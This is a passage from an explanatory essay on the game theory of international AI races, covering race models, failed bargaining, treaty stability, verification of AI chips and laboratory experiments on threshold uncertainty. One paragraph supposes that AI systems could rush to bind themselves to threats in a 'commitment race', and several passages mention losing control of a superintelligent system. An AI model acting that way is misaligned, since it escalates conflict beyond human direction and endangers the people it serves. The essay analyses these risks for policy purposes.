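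Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity (*e*), so when the two are almost level, the leader takes hardly any precautions. The race is always safest when no team knows any capability, including its own. But making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, if skill counts for little and enmity is low. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

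In this model, the harmful information is about who is ahead. Every team already knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are, so the result is compatible with the spillover example, where a state held back because it knew the true risk of disaster.

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, that teams cannot agree to stop, and that no government regulates them. Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple, and suggest that enmity could differ from team to team or that the race could unfold over time. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that developers need some safety to make their systems work in the real world. To the extent that this is true, precautions would sometimes help a team win, and the pressure to drop them would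 be weaker. The model is most useful for the direction of its results, especially that a close race between hostile rivals is more dangerous than a relaxed one.

### Failed bargains between powerful parties

If no single winner emerges, several powers with advanced AI will have to settle their disputes. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) argues that the losses when bargaining fails may "massively increase" with the capabilities of those involved.

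Clifton takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries dispute a territory. With illustrative numbers added, the territory is worth 100 to each country, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. If war does 20 worth of damage to each country, fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, while an equal split is worth 50, so failing to agree wastes 40 in total. If more powerful weapons raise the damage to 200 for each country, the same failure wastes 400, although the territory is still worth only 100.

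Larger losses from war also make it easier to find a deal. When each country would lose 20 from a war, both prefer peace only if each gets between 30 and 70 of the territory. When each would lose 200, both prefer any division to fighting. Wars might therefore become rarer, but since each war would be ten times as damaging, they would have to become more than ten times rarer for the expected loss to fall. Clifton's argument is about the size of the loss, not how often bargaining will fail.

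He thinks it might still fail for either of two reasons given by the political scientist James Fearon. Countries may be unable to assure each other that they will keep to a settlement, or they may have private information about their strength and a reason to bluff. He finds a third reason, that a territory cannot be divided, less plausible, because the two countries could let a simulation they both trust decide who gets it instead of fighting.

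AI may also add a danger of its own, which Clifton calls a commitment race, in which AI systems, or the people in charge of them, hurry to bind themselves to threats. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, since the other must then swerve. Both drivers therefore want to do this first, and they crash if they do it at the same moment.

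Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve the problem either. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments came to the brink of a nuclear war that both would have considered a moral catastrophe. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even superintelligent leaders could have failed to agree, because there are often several reasonable deals and each side prefers a different one. AI systems that developers train separately might also learn different ideas of fairness, as people in different societies do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which the average offer among Western university students was usually 42 to 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57%.

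These are analogies, and the Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that failed bargains between states with advanced AI could do far more harm than failed bargains do today. It is hard to tell whether bargaining would fail more or less often.

### Whether to try to win

Some Americans think the United States should make sure it wins the race to advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches human abilities in general. Katzke and Futerman respond to arguments for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know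 this and care most about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, racing defeats its own purpose.

A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a rival would have reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the AI system was finished. It might use conventional weapons or a cyberattack, hoping to keep the war small. The rival could also steal the research, but then the leader would lose its lead. The rival might do neither if it didn't know about the project, but such a project would be hard to hide. It might also hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

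If the leader got past this danger, it would own a system able to defeat any army, including the leader's own if it lost control of the system. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very sudden jump in ability would bring such an advantage, and that a sudden jump leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the leader did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would be far more powerful than anyone else in their country, and the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

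Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will, whereas the earlier stag hunt required more than a 3 in 4 chance. Verification could therefore be good enough even if it were far from perfect. They also expect verification to be feasible, because training a superintelligence would probably require huge data centres that other countries could observe.

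The best case for building superintelligence first is that, although the technology is dangerous, a rival will probably build it anyway, so restraint would only change who has it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers any result of that as bad as losing control. On these numbers, the United States should build because that carries the lower risk.

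The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this view, since a leader with a large lead can take more precautions. Clifton also sees an initial reason to think that a single dominant power would make conflict less likely, at least once it had become dominant, though he doubts the matter is so simple. An agreement would also be hard to check if ordinary commercial AI gradually turned into superintelligence in the same data centres.

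The comparison of 10% with 20% leaves out war. If building also carried a separate 15% chance of a war as bad as defeat, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and the United States would do better to hold back. An agreement could also lower the 20%. If the chance of China building fell below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back even without any danger of war.

There is little evidence for any of these figures. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, but players risk nothing by attacking. Katzke and Futerman also concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, and the verification they hope for depends on telling a superintelligence project from civilian work. That would become harder if developers learned to train such a system with less computing power or across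 many small sites.

Their conclusion also holds only if governments want security more than dominance. In their illustration, if racing alone were worth more than 10 to a state, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes President Trump's declaration that America is going to win. A rival has to guess whether a government that talks this way is driven by fear or ambition.

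The argument for racing and the argument that racing would provoke a war both depend on AI giving one state a sudden and decisive military advantage. If AI strengthens armies gradually, rivals can keep up, and states have less reason to race or to attack first. Accidents and misuse would still cause harm across borders.

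## Why higher stakes do not by themselves bring cooperation

If AI widens the gap between R and P in the payoff table, cooperation becomes more valuable but not necessarily more likely. A state thinking of breaking an agreement compares R with T, the payoff from cheating while the other side keeps its word. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both states defect however large R − P becomes. Cooperation has a better chance when the same states expect to deal with each other again, because cheating today may bring losses later.

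### How much the future has to count

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed last round. Each follows the grim strategy, cooperating until the other defects once and then defecting forever. A state's discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to the next round. It depends on the state's patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. If rounds are a year apart, a government that values next year at 90% of this year and sees an 80% chance of another round has a discount factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

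A state whose partner has cooperated so far has two options:

- If it keeps cooperating, it gets R in every round. That is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − δ).
- If it cheats, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

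δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the discount factor must be at least 2/4, or 0.5.

A state gains T − R in the round when it cheats and loses R − P in each round afterwards. T − P is the sum of the two. The condition therefore depends on how large the gain from cheating is relative to the gain from cooperating, and multiplying both by ten does not change it.

| Change | T | R | P | S | Discount factor needed |
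|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every payoff is ten times larger | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Failure to cooperate becomes a disaster | 5 | 3 | −15 | −16 | 0.1 |
| Cheating brings a decisive lead | 50 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Racing harms the winner too | 2 | 3 | −15 | −16 | None (assurance game) |

The third row best fits Dafoe's forecast, and higher stakes do help there. Even a rather impatient government would keep the agreement, because it has so much to lose later. In the fourth row only T has risen, and even a government with unlimited patience would cheat if it saw more than about a 4% chance of the game ending in each round. (With these payoffs, two states could in theory do better by taking turns exploiting each other, but they could hardly take turns holding a decisive lead.) AI could plausibly change T and P at the same time, so the net effect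 depends on which changes more.

In the last row, a state whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by racing. If its partner races, it gets −16 by cooperating and −15 by racing. Cooperating therefore gains it 1 in the first case and loses it 1 in the second, so it needs to think its partner is more likely than not to cooperate. This threshold depends on how much worse it is to cooperate alone than to race when the partner races, not on the size of the disaster. If cooperating alone were worth −25, the state would need to be about 91% sure of its partner. Two governments could therefore agree that a race would be catastrophic for both and still race.

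### When there may be no next round

The grim strategy deters cheating only if the victim can retaliate. If a lead in AI let one state dominate the other for good, there would be no later round in which to punish it. Even a moderate chance of this can prevent cooperation. With the original payoffs, a government that values next year at 90% of this year will cooperate if it is sure that the contest will continue. If it sees a 50% chance that one state will win outright within the year, its discount factor falls to 0.45 and it cheats, even though the payoffs are the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar point about competition between AI companies. If AI develops very rapidly, their contest may be more like a single round than a repeated game, and they will have less reason to cooperate.

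The essay *Coercive Cooperation* is more hopeful. It assigns a payoff of 95 to each of two great powers that settle for secure defences, 100 to a power that dominates the other, and −100 to the loser. Domination adds only 5 because advanced AI would make both sides rich anyway. According to the essay, the main obstacle is that governments don't believe mutual security is feasible, and they would choose it if they had enough confidence in each other.

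On the essay's numbers, however, a state could still gain 5 by betraying a partner it trusted completely, and the partner would lose 195. In a long series of rounds, a gain of 5 would hardly tempt anyone, but domination would end the series. The essay's proposal that AI should design and build much stronger defences therefore seems more important than its call for a change of mind, because if neither side could dominate the other, neither could get the payoff of 100.

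A threat to punish a cheat forever is also hard to believe. A study of environmental treaties published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) points out that after a defection both sides would still gain by going back to cooperation, and both know it. They would therefore be tempted to renegotiate. With the original payoffs, a state that expected forgiveness after one round of punishment would gain 2 by cheating now and lose 2 in the next round, so it would keep cooperating only if it valued the next round as much as this one. Larger gains from cooperation don't remove this problem, because the victim then also loses more by carrying out the punishment.

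### Large gains and small treaties

Retaliation is even weaker when many states are involved. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

The FAO study works through one of his models with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Treaty members choose the amount of cleanup that is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Without a treaty, each country gets 3,800. If all ten join, each gets 20,000, but a country that then leaves gets 32,600 by free riding. Countries keep leaving until three remain. The three members get 4,600 each and the seven outsiders get 6,200 each. An outsider that joined them would get only 5,600, so none does. The treaty achieves about 12% of the possible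 gain.

Doubling the value of every unit of cleanup would quadruple all these payoffs, but the stable treaty would still have three members and achieve 12%.

In other versions of the model, many countries sign, but only when the treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. This is the basis for the claim that treaties achieve least where the gains are largest. Countries stay out because their own contribution costs them a lot compared with what it brings them, not because the gains are large. In many problems, that high relative cost is also why so much is left to gain. In the FAO's figures for a repeated version of the game, as many as 102 countries could sustain full cooperation when cleanup costs 0.65 a unit. At a cost of 0.99, the possible gains are more than twice as large, but at most 67 countries could sustain it. If the costs and the initial benefits are then both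 multiplied by ten, the gains rise a hundredfold and the limit is still 67.

The number of countries that can cooperate fully also depends on the problem. In *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Barrett (1999) found that as many as 200 countries may be able to do so on some problems, while even three may be too many on others.

For AI, the pessimistic result applies most directly to a worldwide agreement. Only a few countries can build the most capable systems today, and the FAO study finds that small groups can sustain agreements that make them much better off. That advantage will shrink if falling costs let more countries build such systems. In the model, members can punish an outsider only by cleaning up less themselves. Countries that control the supply of AI chips could do more, such as refusing to sell chips to countries that stay out.

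### Why rivals may miss a deal that suits both

Large losses from conflict give two states a reason to settle, but wars still happen. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why, since both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to the division that a war would produce and avoiding the fighting. The lack of a world government means that nobody stops a state from going to war, but it doesn't explain why a state would choose war over a less destructive settlement.

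His two main explanations, which Clifton borrows, are private information and the inability to commit. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, where war costs each country 20, private information could rule out a deal. If each country believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both 60. Talking may not help, because a weak country would also claim to be strong. AI could worsen this problem if a country's most capable systems are secret and if their abilities are getting harder to measure, as METR has found for abilities relevant to AI research.

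When one country is growing stronger, its inability to commit to a deal can cause a war. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Each has an even chance of winning today, but next year A's chance will be 90%. A offers B a permanent share of 40. Both prefer this to fighting now, which would be worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. Next year, however, A could expect 90 − 20 = 70 from a war, more than the 60 it kept under the deal. It would then have reason to break its promise, and B would be too weak to resist. B can foresee this, so it may attack now, while it can still expect 30 from a war. Fearon stresses that A's growing power is not enough to explain such a war, which also depends on A being unable to commit to leaving B alone.

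If the territory and the damage were both ten times larger, the result would be the same. If only the damage were ten times larger, attacking next year would leave A worse off, so B would have no reason to attack now. Destructive weapons can therefore prevent war, but if a state could use AI to win quickly with little damage to itself, its rival would again have a reason to attack first.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to AI and claims that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. It puts more weight on the inability to commit. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a rival might attack the leader's data centres before it is too late. Both arguments describe motives, but neither establishes how likely a government is to act on them.

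Like Clifton, Fearon is less convinced that conflict arises because the stakes cannot be divided. When two states disagree over which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, for example, one can compensate the other on a different matter, or they can draw lots. But drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, so the underlying obstacle may still be a commitment problem.

A state may also reject a deal that would benefit it because its rival would gain more. Some theories of international relations treat this concern for relative gains as part of what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to argue that this concern depends on the constraints states face.

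For example, suppose a deal would bring government A 10 points and government B 6. Each point of A's lead adds 2 percentage points to the chance that A can later coerce B, and B would lose 100 points if coerced. A's 4-point lead therefore gives B an expected loss of 8 points, which is more than the 6 it gains, so B refuses. If A had no means of coercing B, B would accept the deal.

Advising states to stop worrying about who gains more will help when the fear is mistaken. B in this example has good reason for its fear, and would need protection from A or a more equal deal. This limits the advice of Dafoe, who calls it foolish to squabble over relative gains if doing so makes safe development less likely, and of Askell and her co-authors, who list an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions they want to correct.

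### Conditions for an agreement on AI

Dafoe offers six conjectures about when states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly. These factors correspond to the four payoffs and to the chance that the other side will cooperate, so the two lists are easy to compare. The last column gives a judgement about agreements between the leading AI states.

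| What it affects | Askell and colleagues | Dafoe | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other side cooperates | High trust | The parties trust each other | Mostly not |
| R | Shared upside | Both see a strong interest in an agreement | Partly |
| P | Shared downside | Part of the same condition | Partly |
| S | Low exposure | Little risk if the other side defects | Probably not |
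| T | Low advantage | Little incentive to defect | No |
| What counts as cheating | No counterpart | Enough consensus on what compliance means | Not yet |
| Whether others notice cheating | No counterpart | Easy, public and rapid verification | In part, for large computing sites |

The gaps in the second column come from simplifications that Askell and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that a company either cooperates or defects, and that its rivals know exactly what it has done. Real agreements can fail because the parties disagree about whether someone has broken them.

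In 2018 Dafoe thought that AI compared poorly with other fields on the last four of his conditions: consensus, verification, exposure and the incentive to defect. He was more hopeful about shared interest, if the parties came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to human survival. He was also more hopeful about trust, because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. That reason for hope has since weakened, as the export controls on chips for China show. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely and that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they would need much more trust to restrain themselves.

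The shared interest is stronger than in 2018 in one respect, since the break-in at Hugging Face gave governments a real accident to discuss. But Dafoe's condition depends on what both parties perceive, and it also requires that neither expects to gain much from acting alone. Companies and investors have committed a great deal of money on the opposite expectation. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. They raise T more directly for the company and its investors than for the United States, but a government that depends on such companies for growth may well share their view.

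Exposure depends mainly on breakout time, the arms control term for how long a state would need to gain a dangerous lead after it stopped complying. Dafoe thought the risk would be low if breakout took a long time and if AI could be predicted not to be transformative in the next few years. METR has found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, so that prediction would be bold today.

### What verification changes

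Verification reduces both the reward for cheating and the harm to the victim. Suppose inspectors have a probability *v* of catching a cheat early enough for its partner to stop cooperating in the same round. A caught cheat gets P instead of T, and its partner gets P instead of S. With the original payoffs, the expected value of cheating falls from 5 to 5 − 4*v*, and the expected value of cooperating with a cheat rises from 0 to *v*.

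Cheating then yields less than cooperating when *v* is above (T − R) / (T − P), the same fraction as before. With T at 5, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats, even if the states will never meet again. With T at 50, they need to catch about 96%. An agreement to prevent a decisive lead therefore needs much better verification than one about ordinary advantages.

Better verification also reduces the need for trust. If inspectors catch 60% of cheats, a state should cooperate when it thinks its partner is more likely than not to cooperate. If they catch 80%, it should cooperate even when it thinks there is only a 1 in 7 chance that its partner will.

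Governments have accepted intrusive checks before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a problem with their treaty on intermediate-range missiles that resembles the one in AI. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. Experts solved this with a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods don't yet provide evidence of danger that experts everywhere would accept.

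### What governments can and cannot yet check

Large collections of chips are the easiest thing to check, because they take up space and use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that outsiders could detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The figure comes from a single analysis of open information, and deliberate concealment needs more investigation, according to the study. It also doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether legal and commercial objections would block verification before technical limits did.

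Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to confirm where exported chips are, who is using them and whether that use is prohibited. They suggest that the same methods could help monitor international agreements. But they designed the methods for American export rules, and under a treaty the United States would have to accept checks on its own chips too. China would also need a reason to trust equipment made by an American company.

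It is harder to establish what chips are doing. A state may be willing to show that it is not training a forbidden model but unwilling to reveal commercial or military secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could start from this record, but they would still have to confirm that the declared work was what the chips had done and that it complied with the rules. Governments would first have to agree on those rules.

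*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verifying many kinds of agreement is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments want it enough and the monitored countries participate to some extent. But the vast majority of methods first need years of research and development, so early agreements would have to use simpler and more intrusive methods or cover only what governments can already check. The report also warns that better algorithms could undermine verification, as could spreading training across many sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise calls for pilot programmes and for experts to test the proposed systems by attacking them before states depend on them.

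Counting chips also does little to stop a state from improving its algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to verify limits on the research itself. That seems much harder than counting chips, since a few researchers can work out a new idea without a large building or unusually high electricity use, though they generally need some computing power to test it.

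Catching a cheat is useful only if the other side then responds. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but not what response would deter violations. In the calculation above, the victim's only response was to stop cooperating, which left both states with P. If the cheat already had a lead by then, the victim would get less than P, and verification would protect it less.

Time therefore matters as much as accuracy, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause becomes less stable the longer it lasts. The paper finds that the two leading AI powers would both benefit from restraint and that these gains could fund verification. But each would still be tempted to advance in secret, and a race would remain an equilibrium. The temptation grows if the countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. Suppose a secret project to exceed the agreed limit would take a year with today's computing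 power. Once that power had doubled twice, the project would take about three months. Inspectors who needed six months to detect it would have been fast enough at the start of the pause but would now be too slow, even though both states had complied throughout and neither had pulled ahead.

The shorter breakout time would also make a state's open withdrawal more dangerous for the other parties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on frontier AI. START ran for 15 years, and a party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, was within a month of expiring when they extended it for five years. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran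 out, accusing the United States of not complying. In a nuclear treaty, six months' notice gives the other side some time to respond before the balance of forces changes much. After a long pause in AI development with no limit on chips, a state that withdrew could be far ahead a few months after its notice ran out.

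## When early knowledge of a shared risk helps, and when it does harm

Dafoe advises looking for shared risks far in advance. This helps only if states behave differently once they know of a risk, and that seems to depend on what they learn. They may learn how bad a danger would be, where it begins, or which of them is ahead in a race towards it. Economists have studied the first two in the laboratory and found that knowing where the danger begins made far more difference than knowing how bad it would be.

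### A game with a known threshold

A threshold is the point beyond which a harm becomes abrupt or irreversible. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten, where the aim was to avoid crossing a threshold. The instructions did not mention the climate.

1. Each student had €11 to spend on tokens, and another €20 to cover any losses. The first ten tokens cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each.
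2. Every token that anyone contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten students.
3. If the group contributed fewer than 150 tokens, each student lost €15.
4. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Neither was binding.

The students' game is another assurance game, this time with ten players. If all ten contribute 15 tokens, each spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends with €12.50. A student who contributes nothing while the others contribute 15 each saves €6 but causes the disaster, and ends with €2.75. So a student who expects the others to contribute 15 each does best to contribute 15 too. But if nobody else contributes, one student cannot reach 150 tokens and does best to contribute nothing. Every student then loses €4.

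Without the threshold, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap token costs €0.10 and brings the group €0.50, but the student who buys it gets back only €0.05. The threshold removes the temptation not to contribute, because falling a few tokens short costs everyone €15. As Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the danger can then keep countries in an agreement.

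When the students knew both the threshold and the damage, 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster. Each of the other two failed because one student contributed far less than pledged. In a second version, the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all 10 groups avoided disaster. Even the smallest possible loss was larger than the €6 cost of a fair share, so this uncertainty gave nobody a reason to contribute less.

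In a third version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, and no group avoided disaster. Only one group lowered the chance of disaster, to 93%. When both the threshold and the damage were uncertain, all 10 groups also failed.

The students who didn't know the threshold proposed targets averaging 166 tokens, compared with 152 in the groups that knew it, but they contributed only 77, compared with 151. Most of them (82%) gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged.

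### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

If the group has already contributed more than 100 tokens and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more token lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student. With the usual €0.05 added, the token is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. At a price of €1, the group gains from it but the buyer loses, so the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If all ten contribute 20 tokens, each ends with €10. A student who buys only the ten cheap tokens while the others contribute 20 ends with €18 on average.

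A narrower range makes each token count for more. If the range is *W* tokens wide, an expensive token pays for itself when

15 / *W* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that *W* can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five versions of the game and ten groups in each.

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
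|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, where the theory puts the dividing line. (The first and last rows match the results of 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a second test.)

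This suggests that a rough warning may not be enough. If scientists had narrowed the range from 100 tokens to 20, they would have removed four fifths of the uncertainty, but every group would still have failed.

### Warnings that come halfway

A real warning usually arrives after a long period of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) simulated this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people in groups of six. Each person had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

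Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After the fifth round, a third of the uncertain groups received a vague warning that it was between $84 and $156, and another third a precise one that it was between $108 and $132. The average chance of avoiding disaster was:

- 90% with a known threshold
- 42% with an uncertain threshold and no warning
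- 38% with the vague warning
- 61% with the precise warning

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant.

Even among the groups with the precise warning, only two of the ten contributed the $132, or $22 each, that would have made them completely safe. On average, the ten groups contributed a little over $120, the middle of the range, which left them with roughly a 40% chance of disaster to save less than $2 each.

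People may also learn from a warning that avoiding the danger will take more resources than anyone thought, and they may then fail even if they know exactly how much is needed. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, studied this with 750 people online, in groups of five that held 200 tokens between them. Every group that knew from the start that it needed 100 tokens succeeded, but only 64% of the groups that knew they needed 150 did.

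Other groups began with a threshold of about 100 and learned halfway through that it was about 150. They then contributed much more, but only 28% reached 150 after a fairly precise warning, and 36% after a very precise one. Groups that faced a high but uncertain threshold from the start succeeded about as often (28%). Each player could contribute at most 4 tokens a round, so groups that started slowly had little room to catch up. Governments could face the same problem with AI, since the United Nations' scientific panel has warned that evidence may come too late.

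### From students to states

We can probably learn more about states from the differences between versions of these games than from the percentages. Each student in Magdeburg risked €15 that they had been given, whereas a government risks its country's security and has to satisfy companies, voters and an army that may want different things. The students were also equally rich and equally exposed to the disaster, while states differ in both respects and can hide what they are doing. On the other hand, governments can punish and compensate each other, and they have years to negotiate. It is hard to say whether all this makes cooperation easier or harder than in the laboratory.

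The students also believed what the experimenters told them about the disaster, but governments may doubt that a danger exists or that it is large enough to be worth avoiding. Better knowledge of the damage could then matter a good deal, as in the earlier spillover example, where a state that underestimated the risk went ahead. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that further detail about the damage adds little once everyone agrees that a disaster is worth preventing.

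AI risk is also harder to measure than climate risk, for which negotiators can at least express a threshold in degrees. There is no agreed scale for how close developers are to losing control of an AI system, so uncertainty about the threshold is probably far wider than the range in which the student groups succeeded.

A danger can also be severe and well known without slowing a race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that advance a dangerous technology step by step. In one version, the firms remain exposed to the danger even after they stop advancing, and they stop only if the next step would raise the risk fast enough.

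For example, suppose a firm earns 1 at the start of each year until a disaster ends everything. If the risk is 5% a year, it can expect to earn a total of 1 / 0.05 = 20. A further step would raise its yearly earnings by 10% and the annual risk by 1 percentage point. That would lower the total to 1.1 / 0.06 = 18.3, so the firm stops. But if the risk is already 20% a year, the same step raises the total from 5 to 1.1 / 0.21 = 5.2, and the firm goes ahead. A firm that learns the risk is higher expects to lose less by ending its future earnings, so it is more willing to take the step. The result reverses in the paper's main version, where stopping removes the danger. A warning is therefore more likely to restrain a race if the racers also learn that stopping would make them safe.

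### Knowing who is ahead

Knowledge about a rival works differently from knowledge about a danger. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning about capabilities usually made teams take more risks, but that model assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a chance of winning. They keep the same scores (capability minus safety level), and in a race between two states, A and B,

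chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × A's lead in score)).

The number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.2, A's chance of winning is 55% if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10. When *m* is low, luck largely decides the race, and a state gains little by cutting corners.

As in the older model, the race is at least as safe when neither state knows any capability as when each knows only its own. Making both capabilities public can make the race more or less dangerous. If the states learn that they are almost level, they cut corners. If they learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain by racing, and both can be careful.

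Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher. Openness about capabilities therefore helps most early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and may do harm near the end.

The paper illustrates this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that an honest and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly demonstrated a real Soviet capability,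 and it led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme that he had been content to let run slowly. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race.

These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, because the researchers chose them to fit. The missile race grew out of a false boast, which is not quite the same as a lack of information. Few governments would consider six secret nuclear weapons a good outcome for safety.

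For AI, whether this knowledge helps or harms depends mainly on how much a small lead is worth. States can safely compare their capabilities if a lead brings only a few months of better products. But if it could bring lasting dominance, the most dangerous thing they could publicly learn is that they are nearly tied. Developers can already see how close their rivals are from public rankings of AI models. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, as they clearly could with AI.

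One proposal is to share technology with states that are far behind, so that they don't race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers such a bargain, and most states that could build nuclear weapons have accepted it.

### Warnings that advertise

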